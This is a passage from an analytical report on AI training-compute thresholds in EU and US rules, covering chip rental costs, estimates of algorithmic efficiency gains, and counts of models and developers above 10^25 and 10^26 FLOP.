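Switching to a newer chip saved renters little. On Ornn in September, a run on B200s cost only about 10 per cent less than the same run on H100s, which came out in 2022. Buyers gained much more. Epoch estimates that the GB200, a close relative of the B200, gives 1.76 times as much performance per dollar of purchase price as the H100. In a shortage, the owners of newer chips can charge renters for most of the extra speed. Renters who train with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers may still save more than 10 per cent by switching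 to Blackwell chips such as the B200.

### Why rents rose, and whether they will fall again

Demand grew faster than companies could add chips. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the growth to AI agents, which use a lot of computation on long tasks, and to programs that generate images and video. Developers also competed with their own customers for chips, since the same hardware can train a model or run one.

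Memory shortages constrained supply. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor, limited AI chip production, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Ordinary server memory then became much more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were on course to reach four to five times their year-earlier level in the first quarter of 2026. Server makers raised prices by more than their extra memory costs, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them.

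Epoch's 49 per cent figure reflects none of this because its data stop at the end of 2025, list most chips at a single price throughout, and leave out the price of the server. The measured trend could continue unchanged while the price of a working cluster rises.

The shortage may pass. Chip rents fell 7 per cent in November after the United States tightened its export rules, because data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers tried to rent their chips to Americans instead. Nvidia is also preparing to build far more hardware. Its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier. Multi-year memory deals account for most of the increase, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). But SemiAnalysis predicted in the spring, correctly so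 far, that rents were more likely to rise than fall.

Chips are still getting faster for their price, so one year of rising rents does not refute a trend that has lasted well over a decade. But it shows that the price of a threshold run can rise for a year or more. A forecast that assumes steadily cheaper compute could be badly wrong about small developers in any given year, even if it is about right over a decade.

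A jump in chip rents mainly hurts developers that would have rented enough chips to cross the threshold for the first time. Large AI companies often own their chips or have rented them on four- or five-year contracts, so the jump barely affects what they can train this year. In the earlier example of ten developers, a 58 per cent rise would increase the price of a threshold run from $100 million to $158 million and cut the number who can afford it from three to two. Even so, Epoch finds that hardware prices affect the number of models it expects above the threshold much less than investment does.

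### Experiments and staff

All of these figures cover only the final training run. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run comes to about $5.6 million, which many people took for the whole cost of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek says in its report that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The sum also excludes salaries.

Cheaper chips reduce the cost of experiments and the final run, but not salaries. A team of 50 people at $400,000 each costs $20 million a year, which is more than a run at the EU threshold costs at $2 a chip-hour. For a run at the American threshold, the same team would be a much smaller share of the total cost.

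Suppose a start-up has $50 million and spends $20 million on staff and $15 million on experiments, leaving $15 million for the final run. At the November 2025 rental price of B300s, that is just enough to cross the EU threshold. A year later, the same $15 million buys only about two-thirds of the compute needed.

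## How fast is the compute needed for a given capability falling?

Developers need several times less training compute each year to build a language model of a given capability. The two main estimates of the yearly reduction are about 3-fold and about 6-fold. Both are very uncertain, and published figures range from less than 2-fold to as much as 60-fold. The difference compounds, so the capability of models trained just below a fixed threshold could rise slowly or very quickly, depending on which estimate is right.

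### Two ways to measure progress

Researchers can measure how much less compute newer methods need to reach the same result, or how much better the result is with the same compute. Andrej Karpathy did something close to the second in 2022 with a 1989 program that reads handwritten digits. Ho and colleagues recount that he modernised its training methods, kept the model at its original size, and cut its error rate by 60 per cent.

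A figure like that is hard to compare with progress on other tasks. Hernandez and Brown point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94. Compute is measured in the same unit for every task, so most studies fix the level of performance and count the FLOP needed to reach it. This is also more useful for working out who can reach an old capability without crossing a threshold.

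Many of the studies report a halving time, the number of months in which the compute needed for a given result falls by half. A halving time of h months means the requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, which is 2 for a halving time of twelve months and 4 for six months.

### Image recognition

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a factor of about 1.7 a year. They trained a series of newer designs, mostly from public code, and recorded how many FLOP each had used by the time it matched AlexNet, whose five best guesses included the right answer for 79.1 per cent of the test pictures in ImageNet. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures, and each pass took half as many operations.

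Small choices affect the result. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured fall in compute would have been 30-fold. The result also varies by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold fall in three years.

Their method also can't measure progress made before a capability first appears. No earlier system had matched AlexNet, so nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2010 would have needed to do so. Hernandez and Brown therefore think the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress.

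Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, show how much the halving time for compute depends on the target accuracy. They fitted an equation to published ImageNet results, rather than retraining old models, relating accuracy to compute, the amount of data and the year. On average, the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year. They then estimated the halving time for several levels of accuracy, this time counting only the model's first guess.

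| Accuracy required | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 7.7 months |
| 70 per cent | 7.5 months |
| 80 per cent | 6.7 months |
| 84 per cent | 5.4 months |
| 88 per cent | 0.7 months |

AlexNet scored about 63 per cent on this measure, so Hernandez and Brown had chosen an easy target. At 88 per cent, the compute needed appears to halve every three weeks, which overstates how fast researchers were improving their methods. Old methods might need practically unlimited compute to reach 88 per cent, so any method that reaches it appears to reduce the requirement enormously.

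This makes it hard to estimate how much compute is now needed for the capability that a threshold once represented. If only the best models of the day had that capability, it was a hard target, and a rate measured on easy targets will probably be too low. But the harder the target, the worse the measured rate is as a guide to how much ordinary methods have improved.

### Language models

The figure of 3 times a year comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked at how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences, and fitted the scaling law with yearly improvement described earlier. They tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one in which the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. Their 95 per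 cent confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.3 a year.

The main weakness of these estimates is that newer models tend to have both better methods and more compute, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten. That would cut the 22,000-fold total for 2014 to 2023, if the correction applied to it, to about 2,200-fold, or about 2.4-fold per year. So even a large error in the total would change the yearly rate only modestly.

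Predicting text is also some way from the abilities that worry lawmakers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of mathematics, coding, science and other skills instead. Most such tests are useful for only a year or two, because models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale of capability, and related it to compute with the equation

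capability = k × log(training compute) + b.

Here k is how much capability a developer gains by using more compute with the same recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. Estimating k requires several models of different sizes trained in the same way. Three suitable families were available, all from Meta: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. Their average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at any given time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

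The estimate depends heavily on which model family k comes from. It is a factor of 5 a year with the LLaMA models and 4 with Llama 2, but 20 with Llama 3.1. A low k means that extra compute adds little capability, so better recipes account for more of the observed progress in the equation. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no firm reason to leave it out. With all three families included, the range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

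Based on the same data, capability would rise by about 0.3 points a year with no increase in training compute, though the range is again wide, from 0.1 to 0.5. GPT-5 scores about 1.05 points above the original GPT-4. At 0.3 points a year, a developer that always trained at exactly 10^25 FLOP would make a jump of that size roughly every three and a half years.

The two language-model studies differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only pre-training, while test scores also reflect what developers do afterwards. The largest recent change after pre-training is the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. Reasoning models use far more compute for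 each answer, but the thresholds count only training compute.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough cross-check based on the cost of using models. It tracked the cost of reaching a given test score with openly released models, then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about 3 times a year. The rate again depended on the difficulty of the target. Across all models, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on a set of hard science questions, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

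*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, compares this figure with the one from Ho and colleagues and with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The three imply halving times of six to eight months. But one measures training compute, another measures the cost of using a model, and the third is a guess, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

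### Leading and catching up

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. It estimates that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, including gains made after pre-training.

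This measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. The estimate of 6 times a year is instead based on the models that were the most capable at release. When Ho, Denain and colleagues followed the models with the best recipes, whether or not they were the most capable, their estimate rose from 6 to 9 times a year.

Distillation lets followers reach a capability with less training compute of their own. A developer that uses 10^24 FLOP to train on the outputs of someone else's 10^26 FLOP model also benefits from the compute used to train that model, so its own model looks remarkably efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their data because they wanted to relate a model's capability to its own final training run. That is sensible for measuring how much methods have improved. But it makes their estimated rate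 of decline too low for counting who can reach a capability without being covered, because the EU's total also leaves out the stronger model's training. The compute needed falls more slowly for a developer with no access to a stronger model.

Readers disputed MIRI's figure, arguing that newer models are more likely to have seen the test questions during training, or to score well because they practiced on similar ones. Newer models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which need less training compute partly because they use more when they answer. The author replied that reasoning is an improvement in method, just as the transformer was. Commenting on a forum copy of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic accepted as reasonable that the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but still thought the post overestimated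 progress. Both could be true if test scores have risen faster than ability.

All of these estimates count gains from better data as algorithmic progress, because a developer that trains on better text needs fewer tokens to reach the same result. Ho and colleagues say their method can't separate better data from better use of data. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress may come from data, which would make "algorithmic progress" the wrong name for it. Direct comparisons of datasets suggest a smaller but still useful effect. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the study's researchers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset.

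This affects who benefits, because any developer can download a public dataset, but a company that has paid experts to write training examples can keep those examples to itself.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

The estimates above all assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, doubt that this is generally true. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it does little for small models, or even makes them worse, but helps more as compute grows.

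One analysis of published results estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and that mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the model's parameters for each token, cut it by a factor of 7 to 11. It classes both as compute-dependent. Its compute-independent examples are smaller improvements. By its estimate, layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, and rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order, each cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.7.

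They also trained small copies of GPT-2 at two sizes. The gain in the table is the factor by which a method cut the compute needed to match the unmodified model, so a gain below 1 means the method made training less efficient. Sparse attention and multi-query attention both simplify the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones.

| Method | Predicted type | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
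|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus Flash Attention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The gains from the two compute-dependent methods increased with model size, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted, but neither exceeded 1. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost much of their advantage in the larger model. The last row is odd because sparse attention reached a lower error than the unmodified model at the larger size, which by the researchers' own definition should have given a gain of at least 1. Two model sizes about a factor of two apart are also weak evidence about runs of 10^25 FLOP.

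Gundlach and colleagues removed a modern transformer's improvements one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Most gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains since the LSTM multiply to 21.7-fold, but the methods combined gave only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlap. After adding estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total for small models was about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

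They think scale explains most of the gap. Suppose the part of a model's error that training can remove is p × C^(−a) with an old method and q × C^(−b) with a new one, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. Switching to the new method then reduces the compute needed for the same error by a factor proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the compute the old method needs. If a is three quarters of b, each tenfold increase in C multiplies that factor by about 1.8.

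Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their fitted lines to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The move from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling law, under which developers should increase parameters and training text in equal proportion, accounts for a factor of 3.7, and all other changes account for a factor of 2.6.

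Ho and colleagues reach a much lower figure for the transformer, a factor of 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP. In their equation, the rest of the progress comes from steady improvement over time. They also tested versions in which newer methods gain more from scale, and these fitted the data about as well, so the historical record doesn't settle whether gains depend on scale. The experiments support scale dependence more directly, but they use very small models, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

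In an appendix, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual single multiplier for algorithmic progress as conclusively wrong, but the small experiments behind this claim can't support so firm a conclusion. The appendix also considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them.

### What concentrated gains mean for small developers

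For training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain over a decade at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would give. But these runs use a billionth of the compute of a run at the EU threshold, and a developer can be well below the threshold and still use far more compute than that.

Suppose new methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 for a capability that used to take 10^22 FLOP, and that this factor doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. These numbers are invented, but they show how unevenly the benefit would spread. The costs assume H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, as before.

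| FLOP needed with old methods | Saving | FLOP needed with new methods | Cost with new methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^21 | $5,000 |
| 10^23 | 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 | $23,000 |
| 10^24 | 12-fold | 8.3 × 10^22 | $120,000 |
| 10^25 | 24-fold | 4.2 × 10^23 | $580,000 |

A student with $5,000 gets a threefold gain, while a start-up with $580,000 for its final run gets a 24-fold gain. The start-up can match a model that once required as much compute as the EU threshold, using less than a twentieth of that amount. Gains that grow with scale would therefore do little for people with tiny budgets but still help many companies below the threshold. Measurements on small models would also understate the problem for the law, because they would reflect only the threefold saving.

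The extreme version in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* would lead to a different result. If new algorithms worked only in training runs above the threshold, uncovered developers would gain nothing from them, and the threshold would keep corresponding to the same capability for those developers. Mixture-of-experts is evidence against such a strict limit, because DeepSeek-V3 uses it and was trained with much less compute than the EU threshold.

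Scale can also affect who discovers new methods. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that helps only in large training runs may look unpromising in small tests, so a developer with little compute might discard it. Large developers would then find most of these methods first.

### Three years after a run of 10^25 FLOP

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 ÷ r^3 FLOP three years later. That is a 27-fold fall if r is 3 and a 216-fold fall if r is 6.

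| Source | What the estimate covers | Fall per year | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Language models, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, average | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 |
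| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Test scores, most capable models | About 6 times | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| MIRI | Test scores, catch-up, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2.4 × 10^21 to 4.6 × 10^19 |

If chip rent stays at $2 per chip-hour and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, matching the capability of a $14 million run at the threshold would cost about $520,000 three years later. With a factor of 6 each year, it would cost about $65,000. For the American threshold, all the FLOP figures and costs are ten times higher.

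If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 6 each year, it would also have dropped below 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative threshold for general-purpose models. At a factor of 3 each year, reaching that level would take a little over four years. A model with the capability that once marked systemic risk might then fall outside even the documentation and copyright duties.

These results are much less certain than they look in the table. Cubing a yearly rate magnifies any error in it, so a twofold disagreement about the rate becomes an eightfold disagreement after three years. At 60 times a year, the top of MIRI's range, a single H100 could after three years do in about 32 hours what once took 7 million chip-hours. That is hard to believe, and the most likely explanation is that the rate, which was measured over two years, includes gains that developers can make only once, such as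 the first use of reasoning.

The slower estimates have a similar problem, because they include gains from the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling law, which developers have already adopted. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer of the same size. A further 27-fold fall in the compute needed with today's methods would require new discoveries, and Gundlach and colleagues think that the big ones come rarely and in jumps.

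None of these studies trained a new model to match a capability that once required 10^25 FLOP. The closest to a direct test is Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of two models from 2024. Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which at 40 per cent utilisation is about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. DeepSeek-V3 performed as well or better with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 13 times less compute and below the threshold.

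Sanderson and colleagues caution that the chips and several methods differed, and DeepSeek-V3 attracted attention because it was unusually cheap. One such pair can't establish a yearly rate, but it does show that a developer could match a covered model from the same year with a training run below the EU threshold.

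## How many models and developers are above the thresholds today?

Epoch AI's list, the most recent published one that names its models, has 33 models from 12 developers above the EU threshold. In late November 2026 the list still ended with models from mid-2025, so the total must be higher by now. Only two models have reasonably firm public estimates above the American threshold, and both come from Elon Musk's xAI.

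### From GPT-4 to 33 models

The earliest model on the list is OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Counted by date of first announcement, 4 models were above the EU threshold at the end of 2023, 22 at the end of 2024, and 33 by May 2025. The number of models above the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP grew much more slowly at first. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) reports that two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs passed this threshold in 2017 and no other model did until 2020.

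Part of the growth comes from better record-keeping. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had no compute estimates for Anthropic's Claude 3 or OpenAI's video generator Sora, and the largest models in the database they used were GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch's later list includes both Claude 3 and Sora, and about ten of its models date from before that April. A count for late 2026 will probably also rise as researchers fill in missing estimates.

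The list is also cumulative, so it keeps models that their developers have replaced or withdrawn. Epoch added Llama 4 Behemoth to the list while Meta was still training it.

### Twelve developers in four countries

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP | First of them | Of these, announced January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 | GPT-4, 2023 | 2 |
| Google | United States | 6 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | 3 |
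| Anthropic | United States | 5 | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | 3 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | Inflection-2, 2023 | 0 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 1 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | Grok-2, 2024 | 1 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | Mistral Large, 2024 | 0 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | GLM-4, 2024 | 0 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | 0 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | Doubao-pro, 2024 | 0 |
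| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | Metabrain, 2024 | 0 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | Pangu Ultra, 2025 | 1 |

Three developers crossed the EU threshold in 2023 and eight more in 2024, but Huawei was the only newcomer in the first five months of 2025. The other 10 models above the threshold from those months came from companies that had already crossed it. So the number of models was growing much faster than the number of developers.

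Six of the 11 earlier developers added no models to the list in 2025. The list covers only five months of that year, which is too short to conclude that they had stopped training at this scale. Inflection is the clearest case of a developer dropping out, because Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024, the month Inflection released its second model on the list.

American companies account for 26 of the 33 models and Chinese companies for 4. China's share is much larger in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Those figures also come from Epoch's data, but they include notable models of any size. Some prominent Chinese models were trained with less compute than the EU threshold. Alibaba used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train Qwen2.5 72B, for example, and DeepSeek-V3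 took less than half as much.

### Estimating compute that nobody discloses

Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates most of the figures. This is easiest when a developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, because the usual formula then applies. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip-hours that Meta reported give 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP assuming 40 per cent utilisation, and the two figures match if the real utilisation was about 35 per cent.

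If a developer keeps a model's design secret, Epoch looks for information about the hardware. It estimated GPT-4's compute from the chips OpenAI used and how long the run lasted. For Mistral Large, it divided the training cost by a cloud company's rental price. Such estimates can be very imprecise. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch converts to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, covering almost the whole gap between the EU and American thresholds.

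Epoch labels 9 of its 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models but none of the high-precision entries. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Epoch included Sora, for example, because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI has more computing resources.

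Small errors matter most near the threshold. Six models have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. One is Inflection-2, whose developer reported 10^25, while the AI Act requires *more* than 10^25. The company said its successor, Inflection-2.5, used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, or 8.4 × 10^24, but Epoch raised the figure to 10^25 because the newer model performed better than Inflection-2. If all six were just below the threshold, the list would fall to 27 models and 9 developers, and Inflection, Aramco and Huawei would no longer be on it. Epoch also names 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't rule out. If all of them were above it, the total would be 55 models.

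Outsiders also have less information than they used to. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models.

### Why benchmark scores overstate the compute of newer models

When a developer reveals nothing useful about a model or its hardware, Epoch estimates training compute from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score, and takes the median across tests.

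Epoch checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. For the last three rows of the table, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
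| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.0. Five of the tests involved models below the EU threshold, and in two of those tests the method wrongly placed the model above the threshold.

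All of these models came out in 2024, so the factor of 2.2 doesn't include the error that builds up as methods improve. A curve fitted to older models gives the compute those models would have needed to reach a given score. If r is again the yearly factor by which compute needs fall, a model that is t years newer and took C operations to train will appear to have taken about C × r^t.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a year after the models used to fit the curve. Estimating its compute from its scores would give 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP if r = 3 and 2.4 × 10^25 if r = 6. Both estimates are above the EU threshold, though the model's actual compute is well below it. After two years, the estimate would be 9 times too high if r = 3 and 36 times too high if r = 6.

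DeepSeek-V3 shows that the error can be this large in practice. Matching its test scores to those of Llama 3.1 405B would have given a training compute estimate of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 12 times what DeepSeek used, because test scores reflect effective compute rather than the actual FLOP used.

Epoch tried to limit this problem. It fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family and did not apply them to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others. It also excluded reasoning models. But it still listed GPT-4.1 partly because that model outperformed GPT-4.5, even though a newer model can outperform an older one with less training compute.

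Estimates based on scores can also be too low. Near the top of an S-shaped curve, a large increase in compute raises the score only slightly, so a small error in the score causes a large error in the compute estimate. This might have happened with GPT-4.5. The estimate from its scores is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but elsewhere on the same page Epoch groups it with Grok-3, which used about seven times that much compute.

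### Above 10^26 FLOP

xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the American threshold. At 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP it is far enough above for a moderate error to make no difference. Grok 4, from later in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still described it as the largest known training run.

Two other models might be above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is wrong by the usual factor of 2.2, the true figure could be as high as 1.4 × 10^26. Between two and four models are therefore above the threshold, from at most three developers, all American, whereas Epoch had projected that about ten notable models would be above it by 2026.

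The gap probably reflects secrecy more than a lack of large runs. The biggest data centre Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could perform 10^26 operations in about four days. This doesn't prove that Anthropic has trained a model above the threshold, but it would be surprising if a company with that much hardware had stayed below it throughout 2026.

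### Twelve models or more than thirty?

Some reports from spring 2026 give much lower figures for the EU threshold. *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold*, on the website of the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, attributed a count of 12 to an Epoch report from April. Less than two weeks later, the firm's *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* gave a count of more than 30, also citing Epoch, and said the reason for the jump was unconfirmed. Later in May, the firm's *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed* went back to 12.

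New releases can't explain the jump, since developers announced only 11 such models in the first five months of 2025. And 12 can't be the full total in April 2026 if Epoch had already named 33 a year earlier. The two figures may come from different parts of Epoch's database. The chart in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows only models with estimates to plot, which would leave out models like Sora. DataHub, which hosts a copy of the database, lists separate fields for models "estimated" to be over 10^25 FLOP and those that "maybe" are. The 12 could also be a count of developers mistaken for a count of models, since Epoch's list has exactly 12 developers. Neither explanation is confirmed.

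The higher figure fits Epoch's own list better, though it is probably too low for late 2026. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

### Official signs of who is covered

The companies know their own training compute and must notify the European Commission when a model crosses the threshold, so the Commission should have a better count than any outsider. It has disclosed little of that count publicly.

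One clue to which developers are above the AI Act's threshold is who has signed the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission's published list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. But only one of the code's three chapters is about systemic risk, and the other two also apply to smaller models, so signing doesn't show that a company has a model above the threshold. Microsoft, for example, has signed but has no model on Epoch's list. The figure of more than 180 signatories in The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

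Another possible clue comes from information requests that the Commission sent in August 2026, weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

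The requests are weak evidence that more than 30 developers are above 10^25 FLOP. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, describes two separate sets of requests. One set was about safety and security and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, which the AI Act requires even for general-purpose models far below the systemic-risk threshold. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* also links the figure to copyright. Borak and Arab 48 instead connect the 30 or so companies with questions about safety. These accounts conflict, but under either one, a request doesn't show that a company is above the threshold.

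The published summaries of training data give a rough idea of how many models the wider rules reach. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from a research group at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries in August 2026 and judged that another 20 were missing. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published one. These figures include models of every size but leave out those already on the EU market before 2 August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. That extension would cover any model on Epoch's list that was on sale in the EU before the 2025 date. The models for which the Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties today might therefore overlap little with Epoch's 33.

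Even with full information, it can be unclear what counts as one model. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether Sol was built on Luna or was a separate model. Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model in its forecast, but gives GPT-4o and o1 separate entries in its list, although it thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on an existing model at least as capable as GPT-4o.

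The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Such a list would settle many of these questions for the EU, but none of the accounts of the August requests mentions one. In arguing that Luna and Sol carry systemic risk, AIAL cited their size and abilities but no official classification.

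## How many models will cross the thresholds by 2030, and what drives the number?

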